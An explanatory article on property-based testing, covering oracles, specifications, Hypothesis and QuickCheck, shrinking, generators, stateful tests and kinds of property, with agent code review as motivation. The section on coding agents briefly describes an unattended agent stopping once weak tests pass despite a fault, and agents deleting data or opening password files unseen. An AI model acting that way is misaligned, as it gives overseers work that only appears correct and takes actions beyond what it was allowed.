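# Property-based testing and the limits of machine-checkable criteria for software written by AI agents

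## How anyone knows that a program is right

In property-based testing, a person writes general statements that must hold for every valid input to a program, and a computer generates a large number of inputs to look for one that makes a statement false. Nobody has to supply the right answer for each input, so the method is useful where right answers are hard to find. It matters more now that AI models write whole programs, because they can produce code faster than people can read it.

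The method rests on some older notions: what it means for a program to be right, and how people ordinarily find out.

### Allowed and produced behaviours

A program that plans delivery rounds takes a depot and a list of addresses as input and outputs an order in which to visit them. In the simplest case, a *behaviour* of such a program is one input paired with the output the program gives for it. A *specification* describes the allowed behaviours.

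In *Properties for the People*, a talk on testing and AI agents, Pierce (2026) drew two regions within a universe of all conceivable behaviours. One region contains the behaviours that the specification allows, and the other contains the behaviours that the program produces. Any behaviour in the program's region that falls outside the allowed region is an error.

The same picture can be written in set notation. If I is the set of possible inputs and O is the set of possible outputs, then I × O is the set of all input-output pairs. A specification is a set of these pairs, S, and a program is another, P. The program meets the specification when P ⊆ S, that is, when every pair in P is also in S. The program must also produce some output for each valid input, because a program that never answers produces no pairs and would otherwise meet every specification. For software that carries on an exchange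 over time, such as a text editor or a web server, Pierce's slides replace pairs with traces, which are whole histories of inputs and outputs.

A specification can accept several answers without listing them. If two routes tie for the shortest, both are acceptable, and a looser specification might accept any route within ten per cent of the shortest. A program is right only relative to its specification, so a planner that sends the van to a shop after closing time is still right if the specification contains nothing about opening hours.

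### What an example test checks

Most programmers check their work with *example tests*. An example test runs the program on one chosen input and compares the result with one expected answer. Here is one in the programming language Python, for a function that should sort a list of numbers:

```python
def test_sort():
    assert my_sort([1, 3, 2]) == [1, 2, 3]
```

The word `assert` makes the test fail if the comparison after it is false. In *Oracle Testing* (2020), an issue of the newsletter Computer Things, Hillel Wayne points out that a line like this both runs the program on an example and compares the output with an expected value. Programmers tend to treat these as one step, but the discussion below separates them.

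In terms of Pierce's picture, the test examines a single pair. It is silent about the empty list, about negative numbers, and about lists with repeated entries. Suppose that somebody wrote the function like this:

```python
def my_sort(items):
    return sorted(set(items))
```

The function passes the test above, but it turns `[3, 3, 1]` into `[1, 3]` because converting the list to a set removes duplicates. A second example with a repeated entry would expose the fault, if somebody thought to include one. *The Specification Spectrum* (Livshits, 2026) points out that if a developer and the AI model writing the code both forget the same edge case, the test passes and the program stays broken.

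Adding examples helps, but testing can never show that a program contains no errors, only that it contains some. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had long insisted on this point, and he repeated it in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (1988). His remedy was proof. He called a program "no more than half a conjecture", with the specification as the other half, and said the programmer's job is to turn the conjecture into a theorem. A proof covers all inputs because it is based on the program's text instead of individual runs, but it requires a formal specification, which most software has never had.

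### The oracle problem

A second limitation of the sorting test is that somebody had to know the answer was `[1, 2, 3]`. This is easy to overlook because three numbers are so simple to sort.

This is a serious problem for the delivery planner. Given twenty addresses, it quickly returns them in an order that is supposed to make the shortest possible round. There are about 2.4 quintillion possible orders, and a computer that measured a billion of them every second would need about 77 years to check them all. Cleverer methods find the shortest round much faster, but then somebody has to know that the program using them is right.

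An *oracle* is whatever decides whether an observed result is acceptable. In the sorting test the oracle is the comparison with `[1, 2, 3]`; elsewhere it may be another program, a formula, or a person looking at a screen. William Howden introduced the term in 1978. Elaine Weyuker's "On Testing Non-testable Programs" (1982) challenged the assumption behind most writing on testing that an oracle is always available. Weyuker called a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if one exists in theory but working out the correct output takes extraordinary effort. Some programs are non-testable because people wrote them to find an answer they did not have. Others produce so much output that nobody can check all of it.

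The difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour for a given input is called the *oracle problem*. Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, surveyed 694 publications on it and related subjects from 1978 to 2012. They report that researchers had made many advances in generating test inputs automatically over nearly four decades, but that none of those advances helped to judge the outputs. Generating many inputs is of limited use if a person then has to inspect every result.

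Barr and colleagues formally define an oracle as a *partial* function from a record of a system's inputs and outputs to a verdict of true or false, which means that it may return no verdict for some records. Outputs here include running time, the state of a database and even the heat that a machine gives off. Where no automatic oracle suffices, the last resort is a human being, who may know norms and expectations that nobody has written down. That person's time is expensive, and Barr and colleagues wrote that for most testing in industry, the tester had no formal specification or automated oracle.

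An oracle may also be wrong. In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, Kaner borrows two terms from decision theory for these errors. A *miss* occurs when the tester believes that the program passed although it did something wrong, and a *false alarm* when the tester believes that it failed although it behaved properly. Kaner therefore defines an oracle only as a tool that helps a person decide whether a program passed.

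A test can check some things about a program's output without knowing the correct answer. Nobody can tell at a glance whether a route through twenty addresses is the shortest, but a few lines of code can check that it visits every address exactly once. A statement like this, written as code and required to hold for every valid input, is called a *property*.

### Meeting the specification and wanting the right thing

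The discussion so far has taken the specification as given. Weyuker's paper also covers testers who are mistaken about what the program should do and so compare its output with the wrong expected result.

Dijkstra named the two sides of this distinction in his closing statement to *Teaching Computing Science* (1989), a talk that *Communications of the ACM* printed with replies from Parnas and other computer scientists. The "correctness problem" is how to design an engine that meets the specification, and the "pleasantness problem" is whether people would like to have such an engine. The specification acts as a firewall between the two. He thought they were worth separating because correctness calls for symbol manipulation, while pleasantness calls for psychology and experiment.

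Terry Winograd, one of the respondents, had already objected that proving a program meets a formal specification presupposes that someone has done the hard work of writing one that suits the task. His example was an ordinary drawing program. Somebody has to decide what should happen if the user is halfway through drawing a rectangle and drags the cursor out of the window, because logic and mathematics don't determine the answer.

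Both of them have a point, though the objection weakens the distinction less than it may seem to. Winograd shows that pleasantness can be the larger share of the work. Even so, a machine can help with correctness in a way that it cannot help with pleasantness. A computer can check a program against a specification it can evaluate, but this check will not reveal that the specification left out opening hours.

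When people instruct an AI model, the specification is usually a paragraph of ordinary prose. Livshits observes that a short prompt forces the model to guess what the developer had in mind, and that the guess is sometimes brilliant and sometimes very wrong. Pierce argues that natural language is not the perfect specification language, because its imprecision limits what people can express and makes it harder to improve a specification step by step. Pierce proposes writing specifications as properties that a computer can execute.

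### Coding agents and code review

A *coding agent*, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is an AI model that works in a loop to finish a software task. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) describes a loop in which the model can read and change files, execute commands, run tests and look things up. It takes in the results and repeats until it reaches the goal or meets a stopping condition. Use has spread quickly. In a 2025 survey by the programmers' site Stack Overflow, 31% of developers reported using AI agents, and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 put the figure at 59% (cited in Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*).

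People give these agents very different amounts of freedom. In a closely supervised session, the agent asks the developer for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. When an agent runs *unattended*, no one approves the individual steps or reads the intermediate versions, and the developer sees only the finished work. Until then, the agent has only the checks it can run itself. If it stops when the tests pass, and the only test is the sorting example above, it can stop at the version that loses duplicates, because that version also passes.

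In *code review*, a person reads code changes before a team accepts them. Monperrus traces the practice to Michael Fagan's formal inspections at IBM in 1976. Today it mostly happens on *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code, and at large organisations it takes up ten to fifteen per cent of developers' working hours. Teams use it to find faults, enforce conventions, pass on knowledge, and keep everyone aware of how the software is changing. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of a financial-technology startup, adds that a count of approvals does not capture this shared understanding.

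An automatic check runs the program, or has a tool analyse it, and gives a verdict by a fixed rule. It is easy to repeat without lapses of attention, but it covers only what somebody thought to encode. A person reading the code can notice other problems, such as the planner ignoring opening hours. Reviewers are also fallible. Monperrus cites studies at Microsoft in which review comments were mostly about style, small improvements and the intent of a change, and seldom caught deep errors of logic.

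Reading the code is also different from supervising the agent. An agent may delete data or open a file of passwords while it works and leave no trace in the code it hands over. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, though they did not design the sample to be representative. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely.

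For a long time, engineers could review code as fast as it was written. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, attributes this to luck, since experienced engineers happened to read code faster than their junior colleagues could write it, which is no longer enough now that agents write code. Demirer, Musolff and colleagues (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub and found that AI tools, up to and including autonomous agents, raised the number of recorded code changes by 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%. They attribute the difference to human bottlenecks later in the process, and review appears to be one of them. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, reported by Kerner (2026) in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in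 delivering software. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so the exact figure deserves some caution, though Osmani describes the same shift from experience.

One response is to have machines do as much of the checking as possible. Eisele (2026) states in *Code Review After Code Gets Cheap* that development with agents needs enough specification to make correctness checkable. Kim (2026), in a keynote at the programming-languages conference PLDI, likewise called validation the new bottleneck and specification the problem to solve. But the oracle problem and Winograd's rectangle both remain when a model writes the code. It is therefore still necessary to ask what a machine can check when nobody can state the full right answer, and what that leaves for people to do.

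## How a property-based test works

A property-based test differs from an example test in two places. A *generator*, which is code that produces inputs, replaces the single chosen input, and a property replaces the single expected answer. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, define the method formally. The program is a function f from a set X of possible inputs to a set Y of possible outputs. Most programs accept only part of X, so a *precondition*, pre(x), is true for valid inputs and false for the rest. The property P takes an input together with the program's output and comes out true or false. The claim under test is:

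∀x ∈ X: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x))

In words, P holds for every valid input x and its output f(x). X usually contains too many inputs to test them all, so the computer samples some, runs the program on each and evaluates P, which serves as the oracle. A valid input that makes P false is a *counterexample*, and one is enough to refute the claim. For the delivery planner, x is a list of addresses, pre(x) might require that every address exists, and P might be the earlier check that the route visits every address exactly once.

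Claessen and Hughes (2000) built QuickCheck, the first widely copied property-based testing tool, in about 300 lines of Haskell code. Random testing and formal specifications were already old ideas, but QuickCheck let programmers write properties and generators in the language they already used, so they had little extra to learn. By 2013 David MacIver was working on Hypothesis, a Python library that began as a port of QuickCheck, though MacIver (2015) called the later version "a very different beast". Pierce counts more than four million downloads of Hypothesis a week and lists relatives of QuickCheck in about fifteen languages.

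### From random input to counterexample

Here is a Hypothesis test for a sorting function. Its property is that the output is in ascending order.

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.lists(st.integers(min_value=0)))
def test_output_is_ordered(xs):
    ys = my_sort(xs)
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(ys, ys[1:]))
```

Hypothesis calls a generator a *strategy*. The strategy in the second line of code produces lists of whole numbers from zero upwards, including the empty list and lists with repeated entries. The lower limit of zero is there only to make the later steps easy to follow. The `@given` line makes Hypothesis call the test function once for each list it draws, and the last line compares each number in the output with the next one.

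Suppose that the function under test is this one:

```python
def my_sort(items):
    result = list(items)
    for i in range(len(result) - 1):
        if result[i] > result[i + 1]:
            result[i], result[i + 1] = result[i + 1], result[i]
    return result
```

The faulty sort goes through the list once and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. A correct version would repeat this until nothing was left to swap. The faulty version still turns `[1, 3, 2]` into `[1, 2, 3]`, so it passes the example test from the previous section.

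Hypothesis tries up to 100 lists by default. Lists with fewer than three elements all pass, because one round of swaps is enough to sort them. Then it might draw `[17, 4, 256, 9, 3]`. The function returns `[4, 17, 9, 3, 256]`, in which 17 comes before 9, and the assertion fails. Hypothesis now stops drawing new lists and looks for a simpler one that also fails. Its report ends with something like this:

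```
Falsifying example: test_output_is_ordered(
    xs=[1, 1, 0],
)
```

A programmer can work through three small numbers by hand. The zero has to move two places to the left, but a single round of swaps moves it only one place.

The test would not have caught the earlier function that loses duplicates, because that function's output is always in order. A failure does not always mean the program is wrong. Claessen and Hughes found that their errors were divided roughly evenly among the generators, the specification and the program.

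### Shrinking

The search for a simpler failing input is called *shrinking*. A shrinker makes a small change to the failing input, runs the test again, and keeps the change if the test still fails. The table shows one possible sequence for the list above.

| Candidate | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `[17, 4, 256, 9, 3]` | `[4, 17, 9, 3, 256]` | fails: starting point |
| `[4, 256, 9, 3]` | `[4, 9, 3, 256]` | fails: keep |
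| `[256, 9, 3]` | `[9, 3, 256]` | fails: keep |
| `[9, 3]` | `[3, 9]` | passes: undo |
| `[0, 9, 3]` | `[0, 3, 9]` | passes: undo |
| `[4, 9, 3]` | `[4, 3, 9]` | fails: keep |
| `[4, 4, 3]` | `[4, 3, 4]` | fails: keep |
| `[4, 4, 0]` | `[4, 0, 4]` | fails: keep |
| `[1, 4, 0]` | `[1, 0, 4]` | fails: keep |
| `[1, 1, 0]` | `[1, 0, 1]` | fails: keep |
| `[0, 1, 0]` | `[0, 0, 1]` | passes: undo |

From `[1, 1, 0]`, removing any element or lowering any number makes the test pass, so the shrinker stops.

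MacIver (2019) traces this greedy procedure to *delta debugging*, an older technique that aims for a *one-minimal* input, meaning one that no longer triggers the failure if any single element is removed. A one-minimal input need not be the smallest. If a program crashes on every non-empty list of even length, a list of four elements is one-minimal because removing any one element stops the crash, but a list of two also crashes the program.

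Claessen and Hughes credit a user, Andy Gill, with adding shrinking to QuickCheck, in the form of a function that returns smaller versions of a value. This approach needs separate code for each new type of data, and careless shrinking code can produce invalid inputs. If a program requires an ordered list, for example, lowering one number may put the list out of order, and the resulting failure is not evidence of a bug.

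Hypothesis avoids both difficulties by shrinking the random choices behind an input instead of the input itself. MacIver and Donaldson (2020), in *Test-Case Reduction via Test-Case Generation*, explain the mechanism with a program that crashes on lopsided binary trees. The generator reads a string of random bits. A 1 produces a branch with two subtrees, and a 0 produces a leaf. The shrinking then goes as follows:

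1. The first crashing tree comes from 25 bits, `1101101100001101101001000`.
2. Hypothesis replaces the 11 bits that built the left subtree with a single 0. The generator reads the new string, `101101101001000`, and builds a smaller tree, which still crashes the program.
3. It replaces another subtree in the same way, which leaves `1011000`.
4. It swaps two bits to get `1010100`. This string is no shorter, but it comes earlier in alphabetical order, and Hypothesis uses that order to choose between strings of equal length.

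The shrinker needs no tree-specific logic. The generator produces every candidate, so if it produces only valid inputs, the shrunk input is valid too. Library authors can make shrinking easier by arranging the choices well. In MacIver and Donaldson's simplified list generator, a bit before each element determines whether the list continues, so deleting one contiguous run of choices removes one element.

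This convenience can come with weaker shrinking, which MacIver and Donaldson measured by comparing Hypothesis with specialised shrinkers. On failing Python programs that averaged 417 bytes, Hypothesis got down to 72 bytes and the specialised tool C-Reduce to 71. On C programs that averaged 1,964 bytes, Hypothesis reached only 812 and C-Reduce reached 120. Part of that gap exists because Hypothesis cannot shrink a program below the program generator's smallest possible output, which is 410 bytes. For most tests the weaker shrinking seems acceptable, since the people debugging never have to write a shrinker.

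### Generators

The sorting function accepts any list, so its test needs no precondition. Claessen and Hughes use a harder example, a function that inserts a number into an ordered list. If the list is in order before the insertion, it should be in order afterwards. The simplest way to test this is to draw random lists and discard the unordered ones. QuickCheck did this until it had 100 valid lists or had tried 1,000 candidates, and in one run they print, it stopped with 64 valid lists.

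Another run did reach 100 lists, but 49 were empty and 32 had one element, so only 19 insertions were into longer lists. The chance that k different numbers in random order are already sorted is 1/k!, which is one in two for two numbers, one in 24 for four, and about one in 3.6 million for ten. Discarding unsorted lists therefore removes nearly all the long ones, and it is easy to write a faulty insertion function that works on lists of zero or one element.

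The better method is to build only valid inputs. A generator of ordered lists can draw any list and sort it with a trusted function, or it can start with one number and produce each later number by adding a random amount, zero or more, to the previous one. Either way, the generator discards no inputs, and the programmer can control how often long lists appear.

Such generators are harder to write for more complex data. In *Property-Based Testing in Practice*, Goldstein, Cutler and colleagues use the example of a binary search tree, in which every label is greater than all the labels to its left and less than all to its right. Generating random trees and keeping only the search trees gives correct inputs but discards most of the trees, and a generator that builds only search trees takes some thought to write. *The Search for Constrained Random Generators* (2025) proposes deriving such generators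 automatically, before testing starts. This is still a research problem, and according to *Underpinning Property-Based Testing* (2026), existing methods offer at best partial guarantees about the quality of the generators they produce.

Without either a filter or a careful generator, a test mostly exercises the code that rejects bad input. *Complexity Theory of Randomised Testing* (2026) notes that a random string is extremely unlikely to be a valid C program. A test that feeds random text to a compiler will therefore repeatedly run the code that reports syntax errors and almost never reach the code that translates programs. Similarly, a delivery planner that receives random letters as addresses will keep reporting that it cannot find them, so the test will not check its routes.

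A generator can also be too narrow or too wide. If it leaves out some valid inputs, the test cannot find a fault that only those inputs trigger. If it includes invalid ones, the test may raise false alarms. Naziri and colleagues studied Agentic-PBT, a set of instructions for coding agents. Under these instructions, an agent that cannot avoid both problems should accept the narrower generator.

Even valid inputs may be too easy. Claessen and Hughes tested a *unification* algorithm, which looks for values of the variables in two expressions that make the expressions equal. Every property passed, but they then found that in more than 95% of the valid cases, one of the two expressions was just a single variable, which makes the problem trivial. They called the earlier result a "false sense of security" and wrote a new generator that took one random expression and replaced parts of it with variables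 in two different ways. The trivial share fell to between 20% and 25%.

The probabilities inside a generator also affect whether it finishes. Suppose a tree generator produces a leaf one time in three and a branch with two subtrees otherwise. If q is the chance that it ever finishes, then q = 1/3 + (2/3)q², because a branch finishes only if both of its subtrees do. The correct solution is the smaller one, q = 1/2, so half of all attempts would go on forever. Claessen and Hughes solved this with a size limit that halves at every branch. In *Tuning Random Generators*, Tjoa, Garg and colleagues (2025) adjusted such probabilities automatically to get valid and varied inputs, and the tuned generators found faults 3.1 to 7.4 times as fast.

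Designers disagree about who should set these probabilities. QuickCheck leaves them to the tester. Hypothesis lets the tester decide only which inputs are possible and sets the probabilities itself. Hypothesis' *Domain and distribution* argues that people tune too much for the faults they already suspect. The argument has some merit, but the unification case suggests that someone should at least look at the generated inputs. Both tools can print statistics on them.

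### Testing systems that remember

In the examples so far, the output depends only on the current input, but a database's answer to a query also depends on everything stored and deleted before. The formal definition still applies if x is a sequence of operations and f(x) is the sequence of responses. The generator then produces short programs that use the database, an approach called *stateful testing*.

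The oracle is often a *model*, a much simpler program that should give the same answers. Hypothesis' *Stateful tests* shows how the library tests its own database, which stores sets of values under keys. The model is an ordinary Python dictionary in memory. A test along those lines might look like this:

```python
keys = st.sampled_from(["a", "b"])
values = st.integers(0, 3)

class DatabaseTest(RuleBasedStateMachine):
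    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        self.db = MyDatabase()
        self.model = {}

    @rule(k=keys, v=values)
    def save(self, k, v):
        self.db.save(k, v)
        self.model.setdefault(k, set()).add(v)

    @rule(k=keys, v=values)
    def delete(self, k, v):
        self.db.delete(k, v)
        self.model.get(k, set()).discard(v)

    @rule(k=keys)
    def fetch(self, k):
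        assert set(self.db.fetch(k)) == self.model.get(k, set())
```

Each *rule* is one operation, which the test carries out on both the database and the dictionary. Hypothesis picks rules at random and runs them one after another. Suppose the database has a bug where deleting one value deletes everything under the same key. No single operation reveals this, but this sequence does: save 0 under "a", save 1 under "a", delete 0 from "a", fetch "a". The dictionary still holds 1, but the database returns nothing. Hypothesis may first find the failing sequence with forty other operations mixed in, which shrinking then removes.

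The test uses only two keys so that operations will collide. If every save used a fresh random key, the test would almost never put two values under the same one. Claessen and Hughes drew names from a small set in their unification test for the same reason, so that some would match.

A programmer can also add *invariants*, conditions that must hold after every step, and preconditions that prevent a rule from running at the wrong moment. According to Hypothesis' *API Reference*, a test tries 100 sequences of up to 50 steps each by default, so one run may carry out 5,000 operations. The sequences tried are still a small sample, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length.

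### What a passing run shows

Suppose that a program has a fault and that each random input has a probability p of triggering it. If the draws are independent, the chance that n of them all miss the fault is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of finding it is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one input in a thousand triggers a fault, a test that draws the default 100 inputs will find it only about 9.5% of the time. With 1,000 inputs the chance rises to 63%, and with 3,000 to about 95%. According to the Hypothesis documentation, the default suits tests that people run regularly, and tens of thousands of inputs are reasonable for a one-off check. The Hypothesis developers have seen new faults appear in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, after several million inputs.

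The same calculation gives an upper limit on p when a test finds no failures. The largest p that would produce n draws without a failure at least 5% of the time satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For large n this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians say that p is below 3/n with 95% confidence. After 100 draws without a failure, the limit is about 3%, so a fault that affects one input in 40 could still be there.

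Running the test again adds to n only if the inputs are new. On a programmer's own machine, thirty runs of 100 inputs come to about 3,000 draws. On the servers that many teams use to test every change, Hypothesis by default fixes its random choices, so every run repeats the same 100 inputs until somebody changes the test or the version of Python or Hypothesis. This makes results reproducible, but many passes in a row on such a server are much weaker evidence than they look.

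The more serious limitation is that p depends on the generator. Imagine a delivery planner that crashes when two customers give the same address. If the generator picks each address independently from ten million, a pair will match about once in ten million draws, so a million runs would probably all pass. Real customers who live in the same building might trigger the crash every day. The 3/n limit applies only to inputs from the generator and doesn't limit how often users will meet the fault.

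Real tools try to improve on this by departing from plain independent draws:

- QuickCheck starts with small inputs and gradually increases their size.
- Hypothesis favours the ends of a range of integers, and it sometimes copies one part of an earlier input into another part, which makes matching values far more common.
- Since April 2025, as Hypothesis' *Changelog* records, the library has also collected constants from the program's source code and used them as inputs. If a program treats the number 7,919 specially, the test now has a fair chance of trying it.
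- Hypothesis saves failing inputs and tries them first in the next run. A programmer can also give it a number to maximise, such as the length of a queue, and it will steer later inputs towards higher values.
- fast-check's *Why Property-Based Testing?* describes similar choices in a JavaScript library, which deliberately produces lists with duplicates and numbers near the ends of their ranges.

These changes make common mistakes easier to find, but they make the calculation less reliable. If p only varies from draw to draw, the formula with the average p still gives a lower bound on the chance of finding the fault. If earlier results influence later draws, no such simple formula holds and 3/n becomes a rule of thumb, though it still shows how little 100 passes can establish about rare faults.

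Hypothesis uses a similar calculation for the inputs it discards. Since January 2026, it has stopped a test once the calculation shows with 99% confidence that fewer than 1% of candidates satisfy the precondition. If every candidate fails the precondition and the draws are independent, this takes about 460 attempts.

### Fuzzing and formal proof

*Fuzzing* also runs programs on many generated inputs. Traditionally, a fuzzer feeds random or altered data to a complete program and waits for a crash. Security researchers use fuzzing to find memory errors that an attacker could exploit. Many modern fuzzers also record which parts of the code each input reaches and favour inputs that reach new parts.

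Made of Bugs' *Property-Based Testing Is Fuzzing* argues that the two practices are essentially the same. "The program does not crash" is itself a property, and violating any other property causes a crash if the programmer writes that property as an assertion. This is right about the mechanism, and the tools have been converging. HypoFuzz, for instance, runs Hypothesis tests and uses feedback from the program to choose new inputs. But people use the two practices for different jobs. Goldstein and colleagues describe fuzzing as a way to find catastrophic failures in whole systems, and property-based testing as a way to find logical errors in smaller modules.

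Naziri and colleagues compared specialised fuzzers with property-based tests written by an AI agent. The fuzzers reached more of the code in two C compilers and the database PostgreSQL, but they checked mainly for crashes or, in one case, for a single relation between queries. Most of the faults the agent's tests found were wrong results, which a program can produce without crashing.

A formal proof establishes a property for every valid input, and a test can do so only if it tries every one of them. If the only possible inputs are the integers from 0 to 19, for example, Hypothesis stops after 20 calls. If all 20 pass, and the program always gives the same output for the same input, the property holds for every possible input.

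Goldstein and colleagues place property-based testing halfway between example tests and proof, since it has the precision of a formal specification without the work of proving anything. Testing and proof also work well together. Claessen and Hughes added QuickCheck to Lava, a system for designing and verifying circuits, because the automatic prover could take a long time on large circuits. They would write the specification, build the circuit, test it for obvious faults, and only then start the prover. The tests also caught mistakes that the proofs could not. For example, Lava verified an adder for particular input sizes, while QuickCheck also chose the sizes at random, which often revealed that the designers had forgotten to define one of the cases.

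## Kinds of property that need no known answer

Properties are easy to write for sorting and storage, because a sorted list must be in order and a database must return what someone saved. For many other programs it is harder to think of a property, and *How to Specify It!* (Hughes, 2020) reports that developers new to the method often get stuck here. Its first example is a function that reverses a list. An example test can check that `[1, 2, 3]` becomes `[3, 2, 1]`, but a property has to work for a random list, and the obvious way to get the expected result is to write a second function that reverses lists. That doubles the work, and the programmer will probably repeat any misconception in the second function.

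A test can instead check something easier to compute than the full answer. Programmers have found several kinds of such checks, which overlap somewhat.

### Checking a single result

A *postcondition* is a statement about the output of one call, usually in relation to its input. The check that a delivery route visits every address exactly once is an example:

```python
route = plan(depot, stops)
assert sorted(route) == sorted(stops)
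```

Checking a property misses every fault that leaves the property true. For example, a delivery route planner that visits the addresses in alphabetical order passes a check that every address is visited, no matter how far the van has to drive.

An *invariant* is a condition that every operation must preserve, such as the ordering of the labels in a binary search tree:

```python
new_tree = insert(key, value, tree)
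assert is_ordered(new_tree)
```

Invariants often reveal less than postconditions because they may not mention the input. Hughes points out that if every operation on the tree returned an empty tree, the ordering invariant would always hold.

Postconditions work best where an answer is hard to find but easy to check. *Property-based testing in Python* (De Oliveira, Corgozinho and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tokeniser, which splits text into words and symbols. The splitting rules may be complicated, but joining the pieces must give back the original text.

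### Comparing one call with another

A *round trip* applies an operation and then its inverse, which should return the original value:

```python
text = encode(route)
assert decode(text) == route
```

Round-trip tests miss errors that cancel out. If `encode` writes the day and month in the wrong order and `decode` reads them in the same wrong order, the test passes, but any other program will misread the file. Similarly, a "reverse" function that returns its input unchanged passes the test of reversing a list twice. The single example with `[1, 2, 3]` would catch that mistake.

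An *algebraic law* is an equation between different ways of combining operations. Addition gives the same sum in either order, for instance, and sorting a list that is already sorted changes nothing:

```python
once = my_sort(xs)
assert my_sort(once) == once
```

The function that loses duplicates obeys this law, and so does one that always returns an empty list. A few well-chosen laws can rule out many more faulty functions. Hughes gives two for `union`, which merges two search trees. Merging an empty tree with a tree t gives t, and inserting an entry into the first tree before the merge gives the same contents as inserting it into the merged tree. If insertions alone can build every tree, these two laws determine the contents of every merged tree. Hughes tested that assumption, because deletion or merging might have produced a shape that insertion never does.

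A *metamorphic relation* is a known relation between the outputs for two related inputs. It is useful when nobody knows either output in advance. Hughes credits the idea to Chen, Cheung and Yiu, who used the example of finding shortest paths through a network. It is hard to tell whether a path is the shortest, but it must not be longer than a step to a neighbouring point followed by the shortest path from there. For the delivery planner, listing the addresses in a different order should not change the length of the shortest round:

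```python
a, b = plan(depot, stops), plan(depot, stops[::-1])
assert length(a) == length(b)
```

This check exposes a planner whose answers get worse when the list is in an awkward order, but it misses faults that affect both calls equally, so the alphabetical planner passes again. Many algebraic laws are also metamorphic relations, but a metamorphic relation need not be an equation. For example, it can require only that inserting an entry never makes a tree smaller or, in tax software, that a higher income never lowers the tax when nothing else changes.

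### Comparing the program with another program

A *differential test* runs two implementations on the same input and compares their outputs:

```python
expected = sorted(xs)
assert my_sort(xs) == expected
```

A differential test, which compares the program's output with that of a second implementation, catches both of the faulty sorting functions from the earlier sections. The second implementation might be the previous version of the program, a slow but simple algorithm, or a rival product, such as GCC when the program under test is a new compiler. The test misses faults that the two implementations share. When their outputs differ, somebody still has to find out which is wrong, and sometimes neither is. For example, two delivery planners may return different routes of equal length, so a fair test would compare the lengths.

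If there is no second implementation, the programmer can write a model, like the dictionary that stood in for a database in the previous section. The general form is:

```python
after = simplify(insert(key, value, tree))
assert after == model_insert(key, value, simplify(tree))
```

Here `simplify` converts the real data into the model's data. Inserting into the tree and then simplifying it must give the same result as simplifying the tree first and then inserting into the model. Hughes traces the idea to a proof method that Tony Hoare published in 1972. The test doesn't check anything the model leaves out, such as speed or memory use. A detailed model may resemble the program closely enough to contain the same mistakes, which is also the problem with the second reverse function.

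### Eight planted faults in a search tree

Hughes compared these approaches on a binary search tree that stores values under keys. He wrote in Haskell, but his properties for insertion look roughly like this in Python, with generators supplying the trees, keys and values:

```python
# invariant
assert valid(insert(k, v, t))

# round trip: store a value, then look it up
assert find(k, insert(k, v, t)) == v

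# postcondition: the new key has its value, other keys keep theirs
expected = v if other == k else find(other, t)
assert find(other, insert(k, v, t)) == expected

# metamorphic relation (also an algebraic law)
one = insert(k, v, insert(k2, v2, t))
two = insert(k, v, t) if k == k2 else insert(k2, v2, insert(k, v, t))
assert to_list(one) == to_list(two)

# comparison with a model, here a sorted list of pairs
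rest = [(a, b) for a, b in to_list(t) if a != k]
assert to_list(insert(k, v, t)) == sorted(rest + [(k, v)])
```

Hughes classes the round trip as a postcondition of `find`. The metamorphic relation took him three attempts. He first wrote that the order of two insertions never matters. QuickCheck found a counterexample in two tests, because when both insertions use the same key, the later value replaces the earlier one. The corrected version also failed, because the two orders can build trees with the same contents but different shapes. Hughes decided that the shape did not matter and compared the contents instead. Both failures revealed behaviour he had not yet worked out, rather than a fault in the program.

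He then made eight faulty versions of the code, three with a fault in `insert`, two in `delete` and three in `union`. The table shows which properties catch the faults in `insert`.

| Property | Discards the old tree | Adds a duplicate entry | Keeps the old value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | missed | caught | missed |
| Round trip | missed | caught | caught |
| Postcondition | caught | caught | caught |
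| Metamorphic relation | caught | caught | caught |
| The same relation, for different keys only | caught | missed | missed |
| Model | caught | caught | caught |

An insert function that discards the old tree passes the invariant, because a tree with one entry is well ordered, and it passes the round trip, because the new entry can be found. Restricting the metamorphic relation to different keys misses the mistakes that appear when keys are equal, although a precondition that excludes equal keys is simpler than a special case for them. Hughes found the same pattern in his other weakened properties.

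The invariants missed five of the eight faults. At least one postcondition, one metamorphic relation and one model comparison caught each fault. The model comparisons used one property per operation, while Hughes wrote sixteen metamorphic relations, some of which missed faults he expected them to catch.

The fault that adds duplicates also made the tests of `delete` and `union` fail, although both functions were correct. The tree generator used `insert` to build its trees, so it gave those tests invalid trees. Hughes therefore recommends testing the generator first and ignoring other failures until that test passes.

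He also measured how many tests the properties needed to catch the other seven faults, repeating each search 1,000 times with different random seeds. Model comparisons needed 5.8 tests on average, metamorphic relations 56, and postconditions 77. The slowest model comparison needed 9.8 and the slowest metamorphic relation 714. If every test has the same chance of failing, a property that needs 714 tests on average has about a 13% chance of catching the fault in the 100 tests QuickCheck runs by default.

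Much of the difference comes from how much of the result each test examines. The postcondition needed 50 tests to find one fault in `union`, and the model comparison needed 8.4, though the two are logically equivalent. The postcondition looks up one random key in the merged tree, while the model comparison checks all of them. Two random keys were equal only about 3.3% of the time, so most tests of the `insert` postcondition only checked that an unrelated key had stayed the same.

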